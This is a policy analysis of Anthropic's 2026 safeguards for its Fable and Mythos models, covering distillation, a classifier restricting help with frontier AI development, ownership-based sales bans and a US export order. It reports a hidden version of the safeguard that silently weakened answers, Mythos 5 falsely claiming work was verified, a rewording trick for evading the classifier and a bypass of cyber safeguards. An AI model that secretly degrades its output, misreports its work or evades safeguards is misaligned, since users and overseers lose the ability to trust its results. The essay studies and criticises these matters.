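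Evidence on whether the defenses work is mixed. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after the cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. But the US agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Fable's safeguards did not prevent serious copying. A developer can make distillation harder, but stopping it would require similar protection on every model worth copying.

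### Government action and the law

The White House memo of 23 April 2026 promised to share information with US AI companies, develop defenses with them and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Defense One (2026) reports that it imposed no penalties and named no companies. Sharing information matters because distillers spread their requests over several providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. The companies already exchange some warnings, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited these exchanges. It calls for official guidance confirming that narrow cooperation on security is legal.

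The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill introduced on 15 April, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign organizations that extract US models and the networks that supply them with accounts. Officials would publish a list of the organizations that extract models and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

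The requirement to investigate may be the most useful part of the bill, because officials would have to report what role distillation plays in each laboratory's work. Under sanctions, US cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and US businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face legal trouble. China has already threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to Martindale.

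Existing law covers some of this conduct. Distilling a competing model breaches the developers' terms of use, and fraud with stolen cards is illegal regardless of its purpose. It is less clear whether the copying itself is illegal. Toner says that recreating a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. In May, Anthropic asked for legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal.

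The United States has also acted against Alibaba, one of the companies accused of distillation, in a case about restricted chips. In November, it put Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex on the Entity List over its ties to Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips and says it will fight the listing. Chip controls could also limit distillation, because a laboratory needs computing power to train on the answers it collects. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* urges the government to address the two problems together.

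## Limiting help with building other AI models

A company can also use a strong model such as Claude for engineering work, without copying it. For example, the company might have Claude repair slow training software and then keep the working code. The company's next model is not trained on Claude's answers, but the company finishes it sooner or at lower cost. A distillation safeguard is designed to detect bulk extraction of answers and reasoning, so it could easily miss a customer who sends ordinary programming work. Anthropic's safeguard on frontier LLM development targets this kind of help.

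### How a model speeds up AI development

Building a leading language model takes a lot of programming. Teams collect and filter text, write software that spreads training over thousands of chips, run small experiments to choose a design, and find out why large runs fail. Models that can operate a computer now do parts of this work. They read existing code, change it, run it, measure the result and try again.

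Two tests in Anthropic's June system card measure this skill. In one, Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of about 70 on average. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to reach a factor of four. In the other, Mythos 5 sped up a kernel, a small program that does calculations on a chip, by a factor of 431. Anthropic equates a factor of 300 with 40 hours of human work.

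Neither result means that a company could train its next model 70 times as fast, because companies have already tuned the software they use and engineering is only part of a project. If engineering takes half of a team's time and a model makes it four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the project would only go twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

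Anthropic's own estimates show a similar gap. In April 2026 its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, said in Anthropic's September system card that it suspects the staff's figure was too high.

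### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic's concern about helping developers who may lack matching safeguards comes from Section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report. The section lists three ways Anthropic could speed up other developers even if the direct risks of its own models stay low. Others could distill its models, they could learn its methods from leaks or by studying its products, and its commercial success could attract more investment and chips to the whole industry. The June system card extended the concern to customers who use Claude as an engineer, which the report's list does not mention.

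This reason covers every outside developer, not only those under authoritarian governments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* infers that Anthropic was worried about rivals "especially in China", and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company later described foreign adversaries as the main target. But the system card's explanation of the safeguard mentions no country. Section 6.1 refers to authoritarian governments only as a possible reason for faster progress, which might preserve democracies' lead over them.

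Anthropic concedes in the same section that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time to pass laws, improve safeguards, and study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. But today's training methods may be less likely than later ones to produce models with dangerous goals, and developing advanced AI before chips become extremely plentiful might make later progress less abrupt.

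These considerations are about the pace of the whole field, but the safeguard slows only outsiders, so it reduces risk mainly if the developers it slows would be less careful than Anthropic. That is plausible for some of them, but Section 6.1 raises only the possibility that their safeguards are weaker and does not compare developers' safeguards.

The system card mentions another possible benefit of the safeguard. If Claude had a hidden flaw that led it to sabotage research, it could do so at another AI company, where Anthropic can do little to monitor it. Anthropic considers this unlikely but counts the safeguard as further protection, because it gives rivals less reason to use Fable for major research. This argument better supports restricting all developers, since a careful company could suffer sabotage too. However, the fallback is also a Claude model, so the restriction may only change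 which Claude does the work.

### The hidden first version

The system card that came out with Fable 5 on 9 June described a safeguard that users would not see. When it detected a request aimed at frontier LLM development, Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic named three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user did not write.
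- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal activity while it writes. If the list of numbers h represents that activity at some point, the developer replaces it with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behavior and α sets the strength of the push.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)** trains a small set of parameters and leaves most of the model unchanged. One common form adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, or 100 million parameters, the addition could need as few as 160,000. A developer can apply it only to certain requests.

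Anthropic did not say how much weaker the answers would be. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and protests began within hours of the release. Elie Bakouch, who works on AI training at the startup Prime Intellect, said the practice was lying to the user and noted that Anthropic had not announced it separately, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Goldman reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly.

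On 10 June, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The next day it published a revised system card.

| | System card of 9 June | System card of 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable gives a weakened answer | An Opus model answers in the apps, and the API blocks the request by default |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or why the API refused |
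| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design | The same |
| Stated reason | Faster progress by developers who may lack matching safeguards, and recent models' ability to speed up their own development | Faster progress by developers who may lack matching safeguards |
| Expected effect | About 0.03 percent of traffic | No figure, but little effect on most AI development or research |

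The revision changed what happens after a request is flagged, but not the kind of work Anthropic wants to restrict. It also kept a section on the hidden version's implications for the model's welfare, under a heading that refers to the measures as "competitive use safeguards".

Anthropic now restricts help with work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and the design of AI chips. A pretraining pipeline prepares text and feeds it to a model during the first and largest stage of training. Distributed training infrastructure divides that work among many chips. Adding Claude to an app, or training a small model to sort photographs, should not normally trigger the safeguard.

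### How much current models speed up research

The case for the safeguard depends partly on how much the model helps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. But a company can produce much more code without making discoveries proportionally faster. Anthropic said in June that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mostly in engineering, but that the gain was well short of a sustained doubling of overall progress.

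Mythos 5's mistakes help to explain the difference. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its staff. In 41 of them, the model presented an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it wrongly reported that work was finished or verified. In one case, it told an employee that a revised revenue report had passed a full test, but it failed as soon as the employee ran it. People have to catch such errors, which uses up some of the time the model saves.

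Outside evidence is broadly consistent with this. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

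METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, found the same pattern. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It was still below expert level in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model would probably speed up researchers noticeably and automate limited parts of their work.

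By then, Anthropic had become less sure of its assessment. Its August risk report said that progress had not reached "a doubling of the pace", as SiliconANGLE quotes it, but the company saw early signs of possible acceleration, and its most concrete tests had become too easy to be informative. It also acknowledged that its indicators lag, so it might miss a very recent change.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic restricts the model because it could accelerate AI research, even though Anthropic considers it well below the company's threshold for dangerous acceleration. The two positions are compatible because the threshold requires either a model that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers or a dramatic speedup, whereas a rival could benefit from a much smaller gain. In a related criticism, METR said the February Risk Report overlooked the possibility of substantial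 acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low with the models of the time, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

The evidence therefore supports a meaningful speedup in engineering, but not a doubling of overall progress. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which has redacted many of its indicators from the public reports. A rival could also gain more than Anthropic if it has few experienced engineers, or less if its internal tools are poor.

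### How much the fallback withholds

The delay from the safeguard depends on how much better Fable is than the model that replaces it. Suppose a rival's project would take 12 months without AI, half of it engineering, and Fable would make the engineering three times as fast. The project would then take eight months. If the safeguard sent all the engineering to a fallback model that made it only 1.5 times as fast, the project would take ten months, a delay of two months. If the fallback made it 2.5 times as fast, the project would take 8.4 months, a delay of about 12 days. With that faster fallback, the delay would be about four days if the safeguard covered only a third of the engineering.

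In June, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was noticeably weaker than Mythos 5. It made the small model's training about 33 times as fast, less than half of Mythos 5's speedup. It typically stopped after one round of further improvements, though its best attempts were much better.

Opus 5, the current fallback, has closed much of the gap with the Mythos models. In Anthropic's CoBench test, a model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and must find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly better than Mythos 5.1. The company thinks its lead over Mythos 5.1 may be a quirk of the test, since staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. All three models also have similar scores on Anthropic's general capability index.

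On this evidence, a rival whose request is sent to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 or 5.1 would lose little help with ordinary engineering. The rival might lose more on tasks like METR's training contest, where Mythos 5.1 had a clear lead. The safeguard could also become more useful if later versions of Fable improve and Anthropic keeps Opus 5 as the fallback. But delaying rivals slightly is a weak reason to accept many false positives.

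Anthropic can use its best models for its own research without this restriction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos and does not plan to release it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected in June that if a leading laboratory uses its top model for frontier research while hindering others, it still advances the frontier and also increases the imbalance of power. The objection is sound if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole. Anthropic can answer that it only wants to avoid speeding up less careful developers, but that answer holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it restricts.

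### Separating frontier work from other research

Frontier work differs from other AI research mainly in scale and purpose, and neither is always visible in a request. The software that spreads training over 64 chips at a university can closely resemble the software a large company uses for tens of thousands. A request about a small model can also come from either place, because large companies test ideas on small models first.

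Anthropic's choice of which tasks to limit reduces this problem. A hospital researcher who uses one machine to train a model to read scans does not need a new chip or a distributed training system. Neyshabur's complaint about cancer and Alzheimer's research therefore applies only to some medical projects, such as those that train a large new model. Many others are more likely to trigger the biology classifier than these limits.

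The limits are harder to avoid for people who study how language models are built. Open-model researchers write pretraining pipelines so that others can inspect and reuse them. Some safety researchers train models from scratch to learn how dangerous behavior develops. A classifier would correctly identify this work as involving pretraining, even though the researchers may have no plan to build a frontier model. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the few people who spread knowledge of AI outside the leading laboratories are crucial to its safety. If so, a safeguard could do serious harm even if it affects very few users.

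Anthropic's original estimate also leaves room for many mistakes, because even a tiny share of customers can include many who are not frontier developers. If 300,000 organizations used Fable (a hypothetical figure), 0.1 percent of them would be 300, far more than the number that train frontier models. Anthropic gave 0.1 percent as an upper limit, so the real number could be much lower.

Users may also be able to get around the classifier by changing their wording. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a user who said that Fable helped with research on a model's internal workings as long as the requests kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". The review suggests that such users were mostly joking or guessing. If the trick works, a rival could use it as easily as a safety researcher.

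Information about the user would help more than analyzing a request's wording further. Anthropic already verifies some users in the life sciences and cybersecurity, and it could do the same for academic and safety researchers. It would have to consider how much computing power they have and whether they plan to release a competing model. The conflict of interest would be greater than in biology, because Anthropic would be judging which AI developers count as its competitors.

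### Whether a developer may hide a restriction

Anthropic defended the hidden version by arguing that users can probe a visible safeguard. Each fallback shows them that the classifier has fired, so they can reword the request until it gets through, then use similar wording for the rest of the project. To resist this, the classifier has to cover many variations and therefore flags more harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which would let it launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

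This reasoning is correct but incomplete, because secrecy gives the least protection against the strongest rivals. Anthropic had announced the practice in the system card, so a well-funded laboratory would have known to look for it. The laboratory could have described the same task to Fable in several ways and compared the speed of the resulting code. A graduate student with one project would have found that much harder, and so been more likely to rely on a weakened answer.

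Mistakes also do more damage when the user can't see them. A user who sees a request fall back to Opus can reword it, appeal or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets weakened code may conclude that a promising method doesn't work, and even publish that conclusion.

The hidden safeguard also creates doubt among people it never affects. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that making users worry about 3 percent of their requests does far more damage than openly downgrading 0.3 percent, even if the hidden safeguard affects only 0.03 percent. The first two figures are illustrative, but the argument is convincing because anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning would have reason to suspect sabotage.

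Lambert's objection was more about honesty than numbers. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, which he found frustrating but consistent with its views. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He feared that a later system might silently manipulate a workplace whose use of AI it judged unsafe, though he did not accuse Anthropic of doing this. He asked why the company had not simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, which it did two days later.

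Defenders of Anthropic reply that every AI company limits its models in ways users can't see, for example by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. The comparison shows that complete transparency is unrealistic, but the hidden safeguard was deceptive in a way those limits are not, because Fable would have picked out particular requests and presented a deliberately weakened answer as its normal effort. A company can keep the details of a classifier secret, as Anthropic still does, without misleading users about whether it has intervened.

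In its apology, Anthropic conceded the main point, that users should be able to see which safeguards exist and why. Lambert welcomed the quick change on 11 June, but said it did not fully restore trust.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google places a comparable technical limit on help with AI development. A company could weaken answers without announcing it, and users would struggle to tell the weakened answers from ordinary mistakes. An independent auditor with access to the deployed system and its safeguards could check whether such a limit exists.

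## The argument from authoritarian governments

Anthropic's safeguard on frontier LLM development applies to customers in every country, but the company also refuses to serve some customers because of their location or ownership. It argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI and that US companies should not help authoritarian governments, especially China's, catch up.

### Who counts as authoritarian-backed

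An organization can reasonably be called authoritarian-backed if an authoritarian government owns it, pays for the work in question, or can compel it to hand over the results. A Chinese state laboratory meets all three tests, while a private Chinese company may meet only the third. Anthropic relies on the third test in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), arguing that the law in countries like China can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer.

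How reliably the state gets what it wants is less certain. One such law in China requires some companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites a study which found that the rules leave unclear who has to report and how serious a flaw must be.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary is a harder case because it operates under another country's law, but its parent can still give it orders. A Chinese graduate student in Britain is harder still, because the student's nationality tells us almost nothing about what they will do with a model's help. The Chinese government might pressure the student's family, but it could also pressure a US citizen's relatives in China.

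A company owned by a Gulf monarchy is authoritarian-backed, even if the monarchy is a US partner. But funding alone is a poor test of authoritarian backing, because a small stake gives an investor little control. Anthropic, for example, has accepted money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

The table compares how two restrictions treat these cases. The first is Anthropic's ownership rule, and the second is an order the US government imposed on Anthropic nine months later, which required a license for access.

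| Case | Link to an authoritarian government | Anthropic's rule of September 2025 | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory in China | The state owns and directs it | Bars it | Bars it |
| Private company in China | The state can compel it to cooperate | Bars it | Bars it |
| That company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore | The state can put pressure on the parent | Bars it | Bars it |
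| Chinese graduate student in Britain | Citizenship, and perhaps family at home | Allows the student | Bars the student |
| Company that a Gulf monarchy owns | The state owns it | Bars it only if Anthropic does not serve that country | Bars it |
| Canadian engineer at Anthropic in the US | None | Allows the engineer | Bars the engineer |

### Restrictions by region and ownership

Anthropic's terms already prohibited the use of its services in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organizations that companies in those regions control, wherever they operate, including any in which such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that ByteDance,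 Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

Ownership is a better guide to state control than location, but it is still imprecise. The rule would exclude a Los Angeles game studio owned by a Chinese company, although the studio has no use for military technology. A German robotics company in which a Chinese shareholder held 45 percent would fall below the 50 percent threshold, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the shareholder controlled it in some other way.

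OpenAI and Google also restrict access by location. RTÉ reports that OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, are unavailable in China, though some people there reach US chatbots through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), Anthropic was the first US AI company to stop selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google has since adopted a similar rule.

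### Repression and military power

The policy paper *2028*, which Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning behind these rules. It describes two possible futures. In one, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and China's government uses AI more effectively than its rivals do. Its argument for the first future starts with what AI could do for an authoritarian state.

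Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove that need. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. It also says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

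Repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to do, but it gives little reason to think the government needs frontier models to do it. Facial recognition is an older technology that Chinese companies can supply themselves, so withholding Claude would do little to help the people under surveillance there. Evidence of repression at home also does not establish aggression abroad, which is a different harm.

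Ding's main objection in ChinAI is to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". He studied more than ten earlier technologies with very broad uses and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the US rate.

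The historical comparison is less convincing for hacking, because an intelligence agency doesn't need to build factories or retrain an army to use a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. A hostile agency with the same model could have searched for those bugs first. Ding replies that AI may help defenders as much as attackers, but concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. Anthropic's claim about military power is therefore most plausible for cyber operations and much less certain for the rest of warfare.

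### Whether the leader sets the rules

Anthropic also argues that the political system where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use everywhere. Its main evidence is that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. This shows that China can strengthen governments that already want to repress people, but not that a Chinese lead would make other governments more repressive.

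Ding compares the fear that Chinese technology will spread authoritarian rule with the old hope that the internet would spread democracy, which it did not do in China, Russia or Iran. He considers both mistaken for the same reason. Countries also do not choose between a wholly American and a wholly Chinese system. The US startup Perplexity, for example, has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

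Another objection is that democratic governments can misuse AI too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that AI could infer a citizen's private thoughts from widely available data. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons.

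In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given a US company.

Even Anthropic's refusal can look narrow from outside the United States. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that the two limits mainly protect Americans and leave many foreign military and intelligence uses open. It cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. A reader in Shanghai or Berlin could reasonably ask how a US lead would benefit them.

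The two political systems are still not equivalent, because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public and challenge it in court, which would be far more dangerous for a Chinese company. But the dispute weakens the claim that a democratic lead would by itself produce good rules. Good rules also depend on whether courts and legislatures can restrain the government that has the lead.

### Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable

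In May, Anthropic estimated the US lead to be "at least several months". It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, mainly because of chips. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

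The paper does not explain how such an advantage converts into months, but a rough calculation suggests that a range of 12 to 24 months is plausible for a gap of that size. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as methods improve, and both countries learn the better methods at the same time. A country with one-eleventh of the chips would reach the leader's level after log 11 ÷ log 3, or about 2.2 years. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, it would take about one year.

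But laboratories compete individually. If four US companies split their country's chips equally while China gave all of its chips to one laboratory, that laboratory would have more than a third as much computing power as each US rival. Under the same assumptions, it would be only about 5 to 11 months behind. Smuggling and rented foreign data centers would narrow the gap further.

Ding raises two doubts about the timing. First, chip controls may push China to build its own advanced chips sooner, a drawback that grows the longer AI takes to matter. Second, the expected date for transformative AI has already slipped, from 2026 or 2027 in Amodei's January 2025 forecast to 2028 in the new paper. A temporary lead is most valuable if it covers the period when the important decisions are made, and nobody knows when that will be.

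### What access to US models adds

Governments control chip exports, but a developer can decide who uses its models. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stay close to US laboratories by distilling US models and by using them as tools for research and development. In its less favorable scenario for 2028, continued use of US models for research helps China approach parity with the US.

The paper does not estimate how much progress either use explains. In the hypothetical example of a rival's 12-month project, the safeguard on frontier LLM development caused a delay of at most two months. Most of a 12-month lead would have to come from something else, and chips are the most likely source.

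The ownership rule has also had limited success. It did not prevent the distillation campaigns of 2026, because a fraudulent account keeps its access until someone discovers who is behind it. It probably does more to deter large companies that buy openly and have a reputation to protect. A laboratory that loses access can also use other models, including open-weight ones.

This makes the ownership rule hard to justify by its effect on the lead alone. A better reason is that Anthropic does not want to supply companies that could be forced to work for Chinese military intelligence, just as an arms manufacturer might refuse a buyer who could get weapons elsewhere.

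### Whether a lead makes cooperation easier

Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that these are most likely to succeed if the United States is far ahead. It reasons that a developer with an 18-month lead could spend six months on safety tests and still be a year ahead, while one with a three-month lead would lose its lead. Governments in a close race might also hesitate to regulate their own companies.

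Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. It says that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had published results on CBRN risks. In the US government test, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, while US models complied with 8 percent.

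These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a US lead would improve those models. A laboratory far behind has a strong incentive to skip safety work to catch up. Its government may also see a rival's defensive lead as a threat and spend more on military AI, which the rival then takes as proof that it needed the lead. And a wide lead over China would not end the race among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are each trying to release the best model first.

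Ding doubts that a large US lead would be safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability is low and less dangerous when it is high. This result concerns the number of teams more than the size of a lead, so it supports his doubt only indirectly. He also argues, more practically, that tighter chip controls will damage the cooperation with China that may be needed if chips are ever to help verify an agreement. Anthropic's position has little historical support on this point. The Soviet Union rejected the US plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when they were close to parity.

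China's reaction to the paper was hostile. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. It said little about repression or military AI and mostly attacked the company's motives, arguing that Anthropic's expensive models face cheaper Chinese competition.

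Another Chinese response left more room for agreement. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes a social media account that often signals official thinking. The account called for a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition" and said all parties must draw the line jointly. That distinction would be useful because both governments have reason to keep terrorists from getting help with weapons, and could agree on biological safeguards while still competing to build the best model. A policy that presents safeguards and competition as part of one contest with China makes such an agreement harder.

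### The US order of 12 June 2026

The US government applied a similar argument to Anthropic itself. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States, but not permanent residents. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

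Drawing on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, Dawn reports that Lutnick's stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a license for exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

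The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the government had told Anthropic about the problem and that Amodei had refused to fix it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response for the government's loss of trust.

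There may have been another reason for the order. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the order.

Lutnick's stated fear was close to the one behind Anthropic's ownership rule, which had excluded organizations controlled by certain governments. But his order covered far more people because it excluded everyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. Harvard Law Review calls it odd that he cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries and then applied it to all foreign nationals. He also did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

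Nationality is a poor proxy for intent. The order shut out a Canadian programmer at a legal software company, but a US citizen secretly reselling model access to a Chinese laboratory would have passed a nationality check. The order could even have made the models less safe, because, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He adds that in the long run it would make it hard for US laboratories to recruit the foreign scientists they depend on.

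The order also stretched the law. Export rules could clearly cover a model's weights, but users of Fable receive only its answers. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it. Rozenshtein, however, considers the order's legal basis plausible, especially if the government treats dangerous answers as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

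### Anthropic's objection and the restoration

Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government had given only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

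Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the technical risk. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have got the same help from other models without using the Amazon technique. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also signed a letter supporting its position.

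The government relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 again and exempting both their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to notify them quickly of serious bypasses.

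Anthropic considered the Amazon technique harmless but trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often when users are doing ordinary programming.

### Who decides

Anthropic received the order only days after calling for government authority over AI releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. Outside experts would test the models first, and the law would protect developers against political favoritism.

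Lutnick's order did concern cybersecurity, but it had few of the protections that Amodei wanted. The government published no criteria. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order also came during the court fight over the Pentagon's blacklisting. Sacks denied any connection, but R Street Institute criticized the selective use of export controls on a company the administration disfavored. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government would have treated another developer the same way.

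*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that Anthropic bears some responsibility for the order. No company had lobbied harder for the government to take AI's dangers seriously, and Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release. A government that believed this had reason to worry about any hole in Fable's safeguards. That does not excuse a badly designed order, but it shows the risk of describing AI models as strategic assets in a contest between states, because officials may accept that description without the limits the company had in mind.

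The order also put Anthropic in a position similar to that of some of its own customers. Like a biologist whose request Fable refuses, the company fell under a broad restriction because of what someone else might do, although the biologist can choose another supplier.

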